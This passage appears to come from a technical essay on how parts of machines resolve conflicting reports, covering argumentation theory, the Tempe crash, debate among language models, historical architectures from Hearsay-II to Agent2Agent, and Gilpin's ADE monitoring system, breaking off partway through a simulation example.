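4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave any remaining arguments undecided.

Hunter (2014), in *Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines*, gives an example in which argument c attacks b and b attacks a. Nothing attacks c, so we accept c and reject b, which leaves a with no accepted argument against it, and we accept a too. The accepted arguments, here a and c, form the *grounded extension*. In a machine, we could likewise accept a camera's report if the radar raised a successful objection to the argument against it.

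Now suppose that a car has to choose between two actions, with these arguments (the case is invented and much simpler than the Tempe log):

- A: proceed, because the vision software sees no stable object.
- B: avoid, because the lidar detects a large moving object.
- C: the vision software's labels contradict each other.
- D: rain makes the lidar unreliable.

A and B attack each other, because the car can't do both. If they are the only arguments, a cautious approach accepts neither, because each has an attacker. Dung's theory also permits a bolder approach, which accepts any consistent set of arguments that can answer its attackers. Here that allows either A or B, but gives no reason to prefer one. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. In an example from *dung framework*, a page by the British defence laboratory Dstl, the grass is wet because of either rain or a sprinkler, and a program can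 accept that it is wet without deciding why. A and B have no such conclusion in common, so the choice between them matters.

C attacks A. The software failed to detect a stable object, but labels that keep changing suggest that something is there which the software can't classify. That makes "no stable object" a bad reason to proceed. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it and reject A. A was the only argument attacking B, so we accept B and the car avoids the object.

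D attacks B, and nothing attacks D. So we accept C and D, and reject both A and B:

| Arguments | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | none | none | A, B |
| A, B, C | B, C | A | none |
| A, B, C, D | C, D | A, B | none |

No argument for an action has survived, so the car needs a default that the engineers chose in advance. If the software brakes only when it has accepted an argument for braking, the car will carry on at the same speed, as A recommended, even though A has been defeated. Rain makes the lidar's report less reliable, but there may still be an object on the road. With the harms assumed in the previous section, the car should brake if the chance of a large object is above 1 in 11. Slowing down therefore seems the better default, although the car would then slow down whenever it rained and the labels flickered.

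Suppose another sensor, the radar, supplies argument E: avoid, because the radar detects a moving object. D is about the lidar, so it doesn't affect E. A attacks E, but C has already defeated A, so we accept E. This works only because the reports include their sources. If B and E had both contained only "avoid, moving object", the machine couldn't have determined which of them the rain affected.

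A serious weakness of this method is that every attack succeeds completely or not at all. D defeats B completely, even in a drizzle, whereas a statistical model could lower the lidar's probability a little. Engineers can add an argument that the rain is light, which would defeat D and restore B, but they must then decide how much rain counts as light.

The result also depends on which arguments the parts put forward. Hunter studied programs that take turns adding arguments from private collections to a public one. In one case, a program can argue for a or for b but not both, and its opponent has a reply only to a. The program wins by choosing b, whether or not b is true. Dstl writes that argumentation "is about consistency rather than truth". The engineers of a single machine can at least require every part to submit all its arguments, including those against its own report.

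### An adjudicator for the Tempe car

After the Tempe crash, *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) proposed that cars carry a program to judge such disputes. Several reasoning programs would take input from the sensors, including the output of neural networks. Each would recommend an action and support it with a proof in formal logic. When two recommendations conflicted, an adjudicator would compare the strength of the arguments on a 13-level scale. Level 0 means the evidence is evenly balanced, level 1 that a statement is more likely than not, and level 2 that it is likely. Negative levels count against the statement.

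Giancola and colleagues worked through the crash with two such programs. One reproduces what Uber's software did. It assigns level 1 to the belief that the woman is stationary and to the conclusion that the car does not need to brake. The other keeps her earlier positions regardless of how she is labeled. It assigns level 2 to the belief that she is moving and has not noticed the car, and concludes that the car needs to brake. Level 2 overrides level 1, so the car brakes.

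The reasoning has to be fast, because the car covers about 20 metres every second. An existing theorem prover generated simplified versions of the two proofs in 0.35 and 0.32 seconds. The lidar first detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact, so Giancola and colleagues calculate that the car would have had about 4.85 seconds left to brake or steer. That is slightly optimistic, because a program needs more than one lidar reading to detect movement. The researchers had not yet built a reasoner that could produce the full arguments.

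The example gives little evidence about the value of adjudication. The car brakes because one of the programs keeps the woman's tracking history, and ATG made the same fix without any arguments or proofs. If both programs had discarded the history, the adjudicator would have had to choose between two weak arguments for not braking.

The strength levels address the problem of the drizzle, because a weak D need not defeat a strong B, but someone has to set them. Giancola and colleagues gave the second program's belief a higher level because it rested on several observations rather than one. This is reasonable only if the observations are independent. An adjudicator that only counted them would favor a belief based on the same image repeated by a frozen camera.

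### Debate and voting among language models

All these methods assume that exchanging reasons leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested a similar assumption with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer.

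Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They gave five copies of a model seven tests, which included arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for two models when every copy read all the others' answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
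| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

For both models, the plain vote did best and longer debates did worse. Choi and colleagues also tried versions in which each copy read only some of the others' answers, or one copy combined them all, but on average none of these beat the vote. Both models were small, but a version of Qwen with more than four times as many parameters gave a similar result on two of the tests. In school mathematics, a single copy got 75.7 percent right, the vote 94.3 percent and the best debate 94.0 percent.

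To explain this, Choi and colleagues model each copy's belief as a set of counts, rather like balls in an urn. Suppose a copy has 3 balls for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It then reads the answer of another copy with the same odds and adds a matching ball. There is a 0.6 chance that its share of right balls rises to 4/6 and a 0.4 chance that it falls to 3/6:

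0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

On average, its belief hasn't moved. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

Voting benefits from the copies making different mistakes. If five copies answer independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. Debate makes the copies more alike. If they debated until all five agreed, the group would be right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single copy. Qwen's arithmetic results fit this explanation. One copy was right 81 percent of the time and the vote 99 percent, but after two rounds of debate the vote's accuracy fell to 76 percent. So on nearly a quarter of the problems, the copies would have been right if they had voted at once, but were wrong after debating.

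The urn model leaves out the reasons behind answers, which are supposed to make debate useful. Copies in the model only count answers, so a sound argument has no more effect than a bad one. The real copies did read one another's responses, yet their average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round.

Debate sometimes helped. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists. Debate scored 84.2 percent and voting 82.4 percent, though they give no margin of error for the difference. When copies with specialist roles answered school mathematics questions, two rounds of the same kind of debate scored 80.3 percent, below the 93.7 percent for voting.

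In another experiment, the researchers used the answer key to stop any copy from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9 percent, six points above the plain vote. So correct answers come up in these debates, but the copies can't identify which ones to keep. A practical version, in which copies sometimes adopted the majority's answer, reached 76.3 percent after two rounds, just below the vote.

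A copy that is wrong and never gives way can do a lot of damage. Suppose, in the urn model, that four copies start with 3 right balls and 2 wrong ones, and a fifth always gives the wrong answer. In each round, the four add a ball for every answer, including their own. Their average share of right balls after one round is

(3 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.54

and it falls to about 0.50 after two rounds and 0.48 after three. In a plain vote the stubborn copy also does harm, since it lowers the group's chance of being right from 68 to 48 percent. But it has only one vote, and the other four remain more likely to be right than wrong. In a debate it changes their minds as well, and it does so here by repetition alone. A copy that argued persuasively would presumably need fewer rounds.

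Real debates go wrong in similar ways. Choi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which wrong answers displaced correct ones, and another in which groups often adopted the majority's opinion even when it was a common misconception. Asking models how confident they are offers only limited protection. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that weighting votes by stated confidence did slightly better than ordinary voting, but only after they had calibrated the confidence by adjusting it to match how often the model is right. The adjudicator's strength levels would need the same adjustment.

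These findings apply only partly to a car. The five copies had the same training and read the same question, so none of them could contribute a new observation, but a rain sensor can report something the other parts can't detect. Voting is also less useful when the parts differ. A lidar can't vote on the colour of a traffic light because it can't detect colour, two parts can tie, and three programs that share a frozen camera can outvote a working lidar.

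A machine on the road has no answer key, but its parts can sometimes check one another's reports. If the lidar reports that object 4 is moving and the planner disputes this, the radar can measure the object's speed. If the radar confirms the movement, further objections from parts that have measured nothing are no reason to withdraw the report.

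## Architectures that gave their parts a shared symbolic language

Copies of one language model have little information to exchange, but engineers have also built systems from different kinds of parts that exchange symbols. An early example was a speech recognition program whose parts constantly produced conflicting interpretations, because the sound alone is often not enough to determine whether a speaker said "tell" or "till".

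### Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed until the end of 1976, answered spoken questions about a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a late version with 13 programs called *knowledge sources*. These programs wrote hypotheses in a shared database, the *blackboard*, rather than sending each other messages. Each program ran when the blackboard contained something it could use.

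A hypothesis had a label from a fixed list, such as the word FLYING or the syllable ING, with start and end times and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. It also had links to the hypotheses it rested on, and these links recorded the inferences behind it. Erman and Lesser write in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources* that the links also allowed the system to handle competing partial solutions together.

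The question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" lasted 2.25 seconds. The system processed it roughly like this:

1. One program cut the recording into segments and compared each segment with 98 speech sounds.
2. Another grouped the segments into likely types of syllable, usually three to eight for each position.
3. A third looked up words that contained those syllables. It typically proposed about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary for each position.
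4. Other programs joined the words into sequences, checked the sequences against a grammar, and predicted which words might come before or after them.
5. A rating program updated the credibility of each hypothesis that was new or had changed. When a complete sentence had a high enough rating, another program stopped the search.

When the program translated sound into symbols in step 1, it attached all 98 estimated probabilities to each segment, not just the best label. Later programs could therefore still take the uncertainty into account.

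If the system couldn't distinguish "tell" from "till" or "brings" from "rings", it could keep all four possible phrases on the blackboard, from "tell Bob brings" to "till Bob rings". Two hypotheses about the same stretch of sound automatically competed, so no program had to flag the conflict, and only one could be part of the final interpretation. A scheduler ran the most promising actions first, and when competing hypotheses had similar ratings, it usually pursued them together until more evidence came in.

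This arrangement let some programs correct for the errors of others. The program that looked up words found only about 75 percent of the words actually spoken, and on average about three or four wrong words had higher ratings than the right one. The prediction program could recover missing words from their neighbours. Another program used a rough version of the grammar that took less than 1 percent of the full grammar's processing time, and the full grammar then removed the rough version's mistakes.

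In a test of 23 new sentences from one speaker, Hearsay-II misunderstood about two, or 9 percent, which met DARPA's target of below 10 percent. HARPY, another program from Carnegie Mellon, had an error rate of 5 percent on the same task and used less computation. Its developers had combined the grammar and the pronunciations in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes. The program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, without separate parts exchanging hypotheses about words and grammar.

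Erman and colleagues give three reasons for HARPY's higher accuracy. It was efficient enough to keep more alternatives open, it had better rules for how neighbouring words run together, and its developers had debugged it far more. Only the first clearly counts against the blackboard. Erman and colleagues also expected more complicated kinds of knowledge to be hard to fit into HARPY's single network. The network already took 13 hours to compile, and both its size and the compiling time would grow with a more complex task language.

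A more basic limit was that the blackboard did not suit the programs' internal work. Most of the programs used their own data structures for this, such as a large table of which words can follow which. When the developers tried to move this work onto the blackboard, the attempts either failed completely or made the system intolerably slow. This is good evidence for keeping private formats inside each part and using symbols only for reports.

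The reports also needed accurate ratings. In earlier versions, programs at the lower levels passed on promising sounds and syllables immediately, which did more harm than good because the ratings were too unreliable. The final version finished each lower level before starting the next. The ratings were accurate enough for sequences of several words, and following the best hypotheses first helped there. In one experiment, this reduced the error from 48 to 29 percent and more than halved the processing time. But the experiment compared ways of scheduling the programs, so it doesn't measure the value of their shared language.

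### Remote Agent and Livingstone

A spacecraft has less room for error than a speech program, which can consider wrong hypotheses for a while without harm. The spacecraft may also be out of contact with the people who could correct it. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the program's main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive issued commands to carry it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out what state the spacecraft was in.

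Livingstone received sensor data only after programs called monitors had reduced it to a set of abstract properties. A voltage, for instance, might become "switch on". Livingstone compared these properties with the executive's commands and with a model of how the spacecraft's components behave. If something had failed, it used the same model to recommend a repair to the executive.

The model can also settle conflicts between reports. In an invented example, the executive has commanded a valve to open, but the valve's sensor reports "closed". Either the valve is stuck or the sensor is wrong. If another sensor reports that fuel is flowing, an open valve and a faulty sensor would explain both reports, but a stuck valve would not explain the flow. De Kleer's programs for diagnosing faulty circuits used similar reasoning.

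The executive first tried a simple remedy, such as turning a camera off and on again. If that didn't work, it requested a new plan from the planner, and for serious problems the software stopped trying to fix them and waited for help from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which helped run the experiment. The engineers tested these responses with simulated faults that looked real to the software. The table combines the account by Nayak and colleagues with JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

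| Run | Simulated fault | What Remote Agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 May | camera switch stuck on | made a new plan with the camera left on |
| 21 May | electronics unit failed | reactivated the unit |
| 21 May | sensor failed | blamed the sensor and not the device it measured |
| 21 May | thruster stuck off | detected the fault |

The first run was supposed to last two days. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. Two processes inside the executive were each waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. The same code had run thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. The team sent commands to get more information from the executive, stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon. Overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 percent of the objectives.

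During that second run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the startup sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent met all its objectives. Still, it shows how much a diagnosis program depends on the reports it receives. Livingstone could reason about a broken sensor because its model included sensors, but the engineers had not designed Remote Agent to handle this failure.

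The experiment is strong evidence that symbolic diagnosis can work on real hardware with very little computing power. Deep Space 1 had a 20 MHz processor, and Remote Agent could use at most 45 percent of it. But the team had to fix more than 800 bugs in six months, and even then the planner would have failed to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times. The team also chose the faults in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that nobody foresaw.

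### Polyscheme

Remote Agent's parts had fixed jobs and exchanged a limited range of information. In the 2002 doctoral thesis *Polyscheme*, Cassimatis proposed much closer contact, arguing that separate programs need to do more than send each other finished results. If a planner consults the vision software only after completing a plan, every step that followed a wrong assumption is wasted.

Polyscheme consists of *specialists*, each with its own way of storing information and drawing conclusions. One might use a neural network, another a set of rules, and a third a map. At each step, they all evaluate the same proposition, such as that two sightings are of the same object, and report their assessments in a shared language. A specialist can therefore contradict an assumption before the others rely on it. The specialists also influence which proposition they evaluate next.

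Each specialist translates between its private format and the shared language. In a neural network that recognises objects, the input units represent features of an object and the output units represent categories. Given the proposition that object 4 is a bicycle, this specialist can report its opinion and list the features that would help decide the matter, which the other specialists can check. This is close to giving reasons, but it works because the designer has given every input and output unit a meaning. A modern camera network starts from pixels, and another part can't do much with the information that one pixel is grey.

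*Report #4*, a student's summary of Polyscheme, describes how a robot could revise a conclusion. The robot sees a second robot disappear behind a wall, moving left. A robot that looks the same then appears at the left end of the wall. Since nothing seems to be in the way behind the wall, Polyscheme's specialists conclude that it is the same robot. When the first robot moves closer, it sees a second wall that would have blocked the path. The conclusion depended on a clear path, so the system withdraws it, much as a truth maintenance system would.

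Cassimatis used Polyscheme to build S6, a program that reasons about simple physical events. S6 keeps track of objects, infers events it can't see, and revises its conclusions when new information arrives. It succeeded on many of the scenes that psychologists use to test what infants and young children know about the physical world. This shows that very different methods can work together through shared propositions, but it doesn't show that they work better this way than they would if connected differently.

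The same vocabulary later proved useful for grammar. Suppose something has fallen off a shelf, so some event must have pushed it, and claw marks show that a cat walked along the shelf. S6's language has a term, "Same", for saying that the push and the walk were one event. In "John saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "with the telescope" must belong to either the seeing or the man. Cassimatis treated this as another question about whether two events are the same, and needed little extra work to turn the physical reasoner into a program that analyses sentences.

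This supports the idea that a few general terms can cover situations that nobody designed them for. But Cassimatis worked out the connection between shelves and sentences himself. A car that met something strange on the road would have to find a suitable description on its own, and quickly. Polyscheme's method also takes time, because every specialist must consider each proposition. If each proposition took 10 milliseconds, the system could have considered 560 in total, about everything on the road, in the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash.

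### Matching sights to words in CoSy

Before a machine can check whether reports from two of its parts conflict, it has to establish that they refer to the same object. CoSy, a European robotics project that ran from 2004 to 2008, worked on this problem for vision and language. One of its robots moved objects on a table in response to spoken instructions. When a person mentioned "the red thing", the robot had to work out which object in view the person meant.

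The vision and language programs kept their own representations. For each thing that a person mentioned or the camera detected, a translator posted a short description of its features, such as colour and type, to a shared memory. Another program, the binder, compared these features and grouped the descriptions that seemed to belong to one object. A comparison could be a match, a mismatch or neither, so a missing feature didn't count against grouping two descriptions. The planner then used the grouped descriptions without needing to track which part had supplied each feature.

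The binder needed rules for comparing each kind of feature, and features alone don't always identify an object. If there are two red mugs on the table, "the red mug" fits both, and the robot needs more information. In the Tempe car, a comparison based only on labels would have treated the radar's "vehicle" and the lidar's "bicycle" as two objects. A binder would have had to give more weight to position and time, which the two reports shared.

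### KQML and FIPA-ACL

Each of these projects defined a language for its own parts. In about 1990, a DARPA programme called the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which also produced KIF, set out to create a language that any program could use to exchange knowledge with any other. The result was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Its users called the programs *agents*, because they act with some independence and may come from different developers. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, explain its format. A lidar program could use it to send this message (the content is invented):

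```
(tell
  :sender    lidar
  :receiver  braking
  :language  KIF
  :ontology  road-objects
  :content   (moving object-4))
```

The word "tell" is the *performative*, which marks the message as a statement rather than a question or a request. The *ontology* is the set of definitions for the terms in the content. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends. KQML standardises only what surrounds the content, so two agents that use it still need a common language for the content and the same definition of "moving".

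FIPA-ACL, a rival language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, looks almost identical. The two languages differ mainly in their formal rules for what each type of message means, though both state these rules in terms of what agents believe and want.

Some of the rules would cause trouble inside a machine. In one formal account of KQML, an agent may "tell" another something only if it believes it and knows that the other wants to know, so a lidar program could not warn a braking program that hadn't asked. Labrou and colleagues suggest adding a message type, "proactive-tell", for such cases. In FIPA-ACL, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it does not think the other already has a view on it, so the lidar program could not use "inform" to correct a radar program that it knew disagreed. It could use "disconfirm", which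 tells an agent that something it believes is false, but it would have to keep track of the radar program's beliefs to choose the right message type.

### Singh's objection

In 1998, Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that nobody outside an agent can check whether it follows such rules. If an agent sends the message "inform(raining)", an inspector must find out whether the agent believes it is raining. The inspector could look for the word "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs", but most practical agents have no such structure. Even two agents with identical lists of beliefs could behave differently if the rest of their code differed. If the inspector doesn't insist on a list, the designer can claim that the agent believes almost anything, so whether it complies depends on how the designer has documented it.

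*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) restates the objection and proposes defining messages by their social meaning instead. Under this approach, an agent that takes on a role also takes on public commitments. A selling agent, for example, might have to answer requests for a price, quote the same price to everyone within a certain period, and honour the quote if the buyer accepts in time. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the agent kept its commitments.

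The objection is at least as serious for a modern car as it was for the agents of the 1990s, even if one company builds the whole car. Its engineers can read the code of every part, but a neural network has no list of beliefs, and its code doesn't reveal what it has concluded about object 4. A commitment would be easier to test than a belief. The lidar program could be bound to supply the positions behind "moving" on request, and to withdraw the report if later scans showed no movement. A program could check the log to see whether it had done so. This check would miss some faults, since a sensor with a frozen picture could supply its old positions promptly and keep every commitment.

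By 1999, different implementations of KQML generally couldn't work together. Singh blamed this partly on definitions that developers could each interpret in their own way. Labrou and colleagues thought the main cause was that research groups gained nothing from making their agents compatible with anyone else's. They also said that every project wrote its own software for sending messages and finding other agents, and that there was no common service where a new agent could register.

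These explanations are compatible, but Labrou and colleagues probably identified the more immediate cause. They expected most programmers to follow their own intuitive idea of what "tell" means, whatever the formal definition, so a better definition would have had little effect on its own. Singh describes a similar problem in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018). A fixed set of message types rarely fits an application exactly, so developers add undocumented meanings of their own. Singh recommends that each application define its own message types in terms of commitments.

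### Agent2Agent

In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation. It is mainly for agents built on large language models. The protocol standardises several things that KQML's users had to build for themselves. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of its skills, address and how to log in to it. One agent can give another a task, which has a status from a fixed list, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "failed". Messages and results can contain text, files and structured data.

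A2A leaves most of a message's meaning undefined. It has no counterpart to "tell" or "ask", so whether a message is a claim, a question or an objection depends on its wording. The agent card describes skills in ordinary English. Developers can agree on a format for structured data and add it as an extension, but the basic protocol doesn't define terms like "moving" or require an agent to give the grounds for a claim. Language models can often make sense of free text, so a formal content language is less necessary than it was for the programs of the 1990s.

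The protocol also lets agents keep their internal state, plans and tools private. That suits companies that want their agents to cooperate without revealing how they work, but it is nearly the opposite of having each part report its state so that others can dispute it. A2A partly meets Singh's demand for public meaning, since both sides can see a task's status and whether any result has arrived. But if an agent marks a task "completed" and sends a wrong answer, the protocol itself cannot detect the error.

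### What helped and what got in the way

| System | What the shared language expressed | Who translated | How the system settled conflicts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | sounds, words and phrases, with times and ratings | each program | credibility ratings | slower and less accurate than HARPY |
| Remote Agent | commands and abstract properties of components | monitors | a model of the spacecraft | needed a model and months of testing |
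| Polyscheme | propositions about objects, events and time | each specialist | opinions on one proposition at a time | every specialist must consider each step |
| CoSy binding | features of things seen or mentioned | a translator for each subsystem | comparison of features | needed rules for each kind of feature |
| KQML and FIPA-ACL | type of message, sender, receiver and vocabulary | each agent's developers | left to the agents | incompatible implementations |
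| Agent2Agent | skills, tasks and their status | each agent's developers | left to the agents | meaning mostly in free text |

A shared language seems easiest to establish when one team controls the sender and receiver of every message. The Remote Agent team could test the monitors, Livingstone and the executive together, and fix any part that used a term differently. KQML depended on independent groups doing this testing and fixing for each other's benefit.

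Hearsay-II shows another reason a shared language may fall out of use. Its flexible design was valuable while researchers were still finding out which kinds of knowledge a speech system needs, because they could add or remove component programs fairly easily. Once developers know a good method for a task, Erman and colleagues write, it is usually faster to build that method directly, as HARPY's developers did. Engineers working on a car might likewise use symbolic reports to discover that the path predictor needs an object's earlier positions, then connect the predictor directly to the part that supplies them and drop the reports.

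The blackboard outlasted the speech program, and by 1980 other researchers had adapted it to interpret images, work out the structure of protein crystals and plan errands. They reused its arrangement but not its vocabulary, since terms for syllables and words were no use for proteins. The planning program's blackboard had five sections, because different kinds of decision needed different terms.

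Deep Space 1's managers also had reasons to accept Remote Agent that were unrelated to its language. Ground controllers could shut it off with a single command, and Nayak and colleagues call this tight control an important factor in convincing the project. The managers remained cautious about untested code. After the deadlock, the team had a repair ready within a day, but the managers chose not to send it to the spacecraft and ran the second experiment with the fault unrepaired.

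## A driving system whose subsystems argue: Anomaly Detection through Explanations

Remote Agent could diagnose Deep Space 1 because engineers had written a model of how the spacecraft's components behave. Nobody can write such a model of a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Gilpin designed Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), the main system in the MIT thesis, for machines with parts like this. ADE checks each subsystem's output against general rules about the world, and when outputs conflict, it compares the reasons given for them. The thesis applies ADE to a simplified self-driving car with three sources of reports: vision, lidar, and "tactics", which covers the brakes, steering and power.

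### Committees and a supervisor

Gilpin based the design on human organisations. The members of a committee see each other's work, so they can correct mistakes or expel a colleague. This is less efficient than giving each task to one person, but a single bad member does less damage. Each committee has its own technical language, and people who sit on several committees carry information between them. A supervisor sets the goals. If the supervisor behaves badly, the members can complain to a higher committee that the supervisor belongs to.

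The brakes, steering and power control form one committee because they share the task of moving the car and send messages in the same format. Vision, lidar and tactics each have a reasonableness monitor, like the one that rejected the moving mailbox. A supervising program, the *synthesizer*, decides which reports to trust.

The car is simpler than the analogy suggests. Its subsystems don't respond to one another's reports, because each monitor checks only its own subsystem and the synthesizer makes all the comparisons. No higher committee oversees the synthesizer, so a person has to correct its priorities if they are wrong. The synthesizer also needs reports that overlap. Vision and lidar both detect objects on the road, but tactics has information only about the car's own movement. Gilpin notes that if no two reports concerned the same thing, the synthesizer could only summarise them.

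### From readings to descriptions

Vision software already produces labels, so it needs little translation. Lidar needs much more. The simulated lidar in the thesis takes a reading every two degrees around the car, at 11 angles from horizontal to 10 degrees downwards, which makes 1,980 readings in all. The interpreter looks for neighbouring readings that seem to come from one object. If the object's two edges are at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the angle between them is *θ*, its width *x* follows from the law of cosines:

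*x*² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*d*₁*d*₂ cos *θ*

An object 2 metres wide with both edges 4 metres away covers 29 degrees, or 14 to 15 readings at each height. At 30 metres it would cover less than 4 degrees and get only one or two readings, which is too few to measure its width well.

The interpreter can also describe an object's movement by following it for several seconds. Gilpin tested it on simulated parallel parking, where it could explain, for instance, that a driver made an error while backing up because the car went past the permitted distance.

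The method did worse on real lidar data from the nuScenes recordings, where it found only about half the objects. It missed distant ones and merged some that were close together. Gilpin therefore used the hand-curated boxes that the data set provides around each object, and the interpreter turned each box into a description such as "to the right, far away, small, slowly moving". This was a large concession, because the interpreter no longer had to find the objects, only describe them.

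The tactics reports come from the car's log. A simulated car records nine kinds of reading every 0.005 seconds, and a program reduces them to terms such as "increasing" and "decreasing". The program then finds intervals worth explaining, such as a period when the car was braking and turning at once, and passes them to two models built with Sussman's propagators, one of the mechanical parts and one of the forces on the wheels. For a simulated skid, the second model reported that the rear tyres had lost their grip, with the change in force as the reason and the accelerometer readings as supporting evidence. This is a proper causal explanation, but the models produced it after the drive, and Gilpin says they would need to be faster to work in a moving car.

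### Checking a report against common sense

A reasonableness monitor needs only a subsystem's output and no access to how the subsystem works. The first version checked sentences about a scene:

1. A parser picks out the actor, the verb, the object and any context, such as "in a storm".
2. The monitor looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and follows its "is a" links to the nearest of five basic actions: ingesting, expelling, grasping, moving and propelling. These come from Roger Schank's theory of how to represent the meaning of sentences.
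3. It places the actor and the object in broad classes, such as person, animal, plant, vehicle or object, in the same way.
4. It checks whether that class of actor can perform the action, and whether the action can apply to that class of object.

"A man pushes the wind" fails the last test. A person can propel things, but ConceptNet doesn't link the wind to anything a person can propel.

In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) adapted the monitor to other kinds of input. For driving plans, it uses rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A script found 221 possible rules in the manual, and Gilpin cut them to 90.

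The monitor made 18 errors on 100 invented scene descriptions, half of them reasonable. It rejected 10 reasonable descriptions and accepted 8 unreasonable ones. The parser caused 4 of these errors and ConceptNet the other 14. For example, ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and wrongly lists food as an animal. Animals can move, so the monitor validly inferred that a hamburger can too, and accepted a description of one crossing the street.

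The monitor judged all 24 driving plans correctly, but the test was simple. The plans covered every combination of four traffic light states, three actions by the car, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin and Kagal expected that a working vehicle would need more complicated rules and that accuracy might then fall.

A monitor of this kind can also miss plausible errors, because it tests whether a description is possible, not whether it matches the scene. If vision software mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the monitor accepts "a cyclist crosses the street." Gilpin points out that captions from real image software are often wrong in this way, but had not yet tested the monitor on them. The monitor's reasons are grounds for trusting or doubting the vision network's output, but they don't describe the internal state that produced it. Gilpin planned to combine the monitors with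 methods that examine a network's internal representations.

In the user study, 100 people recruited online rated how convincing they found 40 of the monitor's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.94. Participants gave slightly higher ratings when the monitor had accepted a description or plan than when it had rejected one, but the difference was not statistically significant. A convincing explanation can still be incomplete. In one sample, the monitor rejects driving on at a yellow light because yellow means "stop if safe", without checking whether stopping would be safe. The thesis cites Herman's warning that relying on human ratings can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

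Each subsystem's monitor in ADE has its own rules and labels an output unreasonable if no rule supports it. This default is risky in unforeseen situations, where a correct report may describe something that no rule covers. Gilpin reduces this risk by having the synthesizer give unreasonable reports less weight instead of ignoring them. Gilpin also concedes that reasonableness should be a score rather than a yes or no.

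### Priorities and the definition of a threat

When reports conflict, the synthesizer consults a list of priorities. The first is the passengers' safety, followed by how safe they feel, their comfort, and efficiency, such as a short route. Gilpin implemented only the first, which rests on this definition of a threat:

*x* is a threat in state *s* ⇔ *x* is moving, *x* is near the car, and *x* is large, all in state *s*

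The symbol ⇔ means that each side implies the other, so an object that lacks any of the three properties is not a threat. The passengers are safe between one state *s* and the next state *t* if the car's velocity has the same description in both and no object is a threat in either. The program works backwards from this goal to a tree of conditions that it can test:

```
the passengers are safe
  AND  the car's velocity is the same in s and t
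       no object is a threat in s or t
         for each object and state, OR
              it is not moving
              it is not near
              it is not large
```

An investigator can query the same tree afterwards. For instance, if an object counted as a threat, the tree shows that the result would have been different had the object been farther away.

The definition leaves out some obvious dangers. A lorry parked across the lane is large and near, but it isn't moving, so a car could drive straight at it and the passengers would still be safe under the rule. A child running into the road might not count as large. The rule also covers only the safety of the people inside the car, so it protects a pedestrian only if she is big enough to count as a threat to them. Engineers could fix each fault by adding another rule, but they would have to foresee the need for it. They would also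 have to set boundaries for "large" and "near", and any fixed boundary loses information.

Gilpin sets the priorities by hand and suggests that a future system could learn them from passengers' feedback. That might work for comfort, but it seems a poor way to learn about safety, since most passengers will never be in a crash that shows which priority was wrong.

### The Tempe crash in simulation

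Gilpin and colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the resulting log. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length. Gilpin also entered the vision reports manually instead of using a working vision system. Their labels switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, following the NTSB's preliminary report.

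The monitors then produced these triples, slightly simplified here:

```
vision   (monitor, judgement, unreasonable)
         (labels, consistent, false)
         (labels, same location, true)
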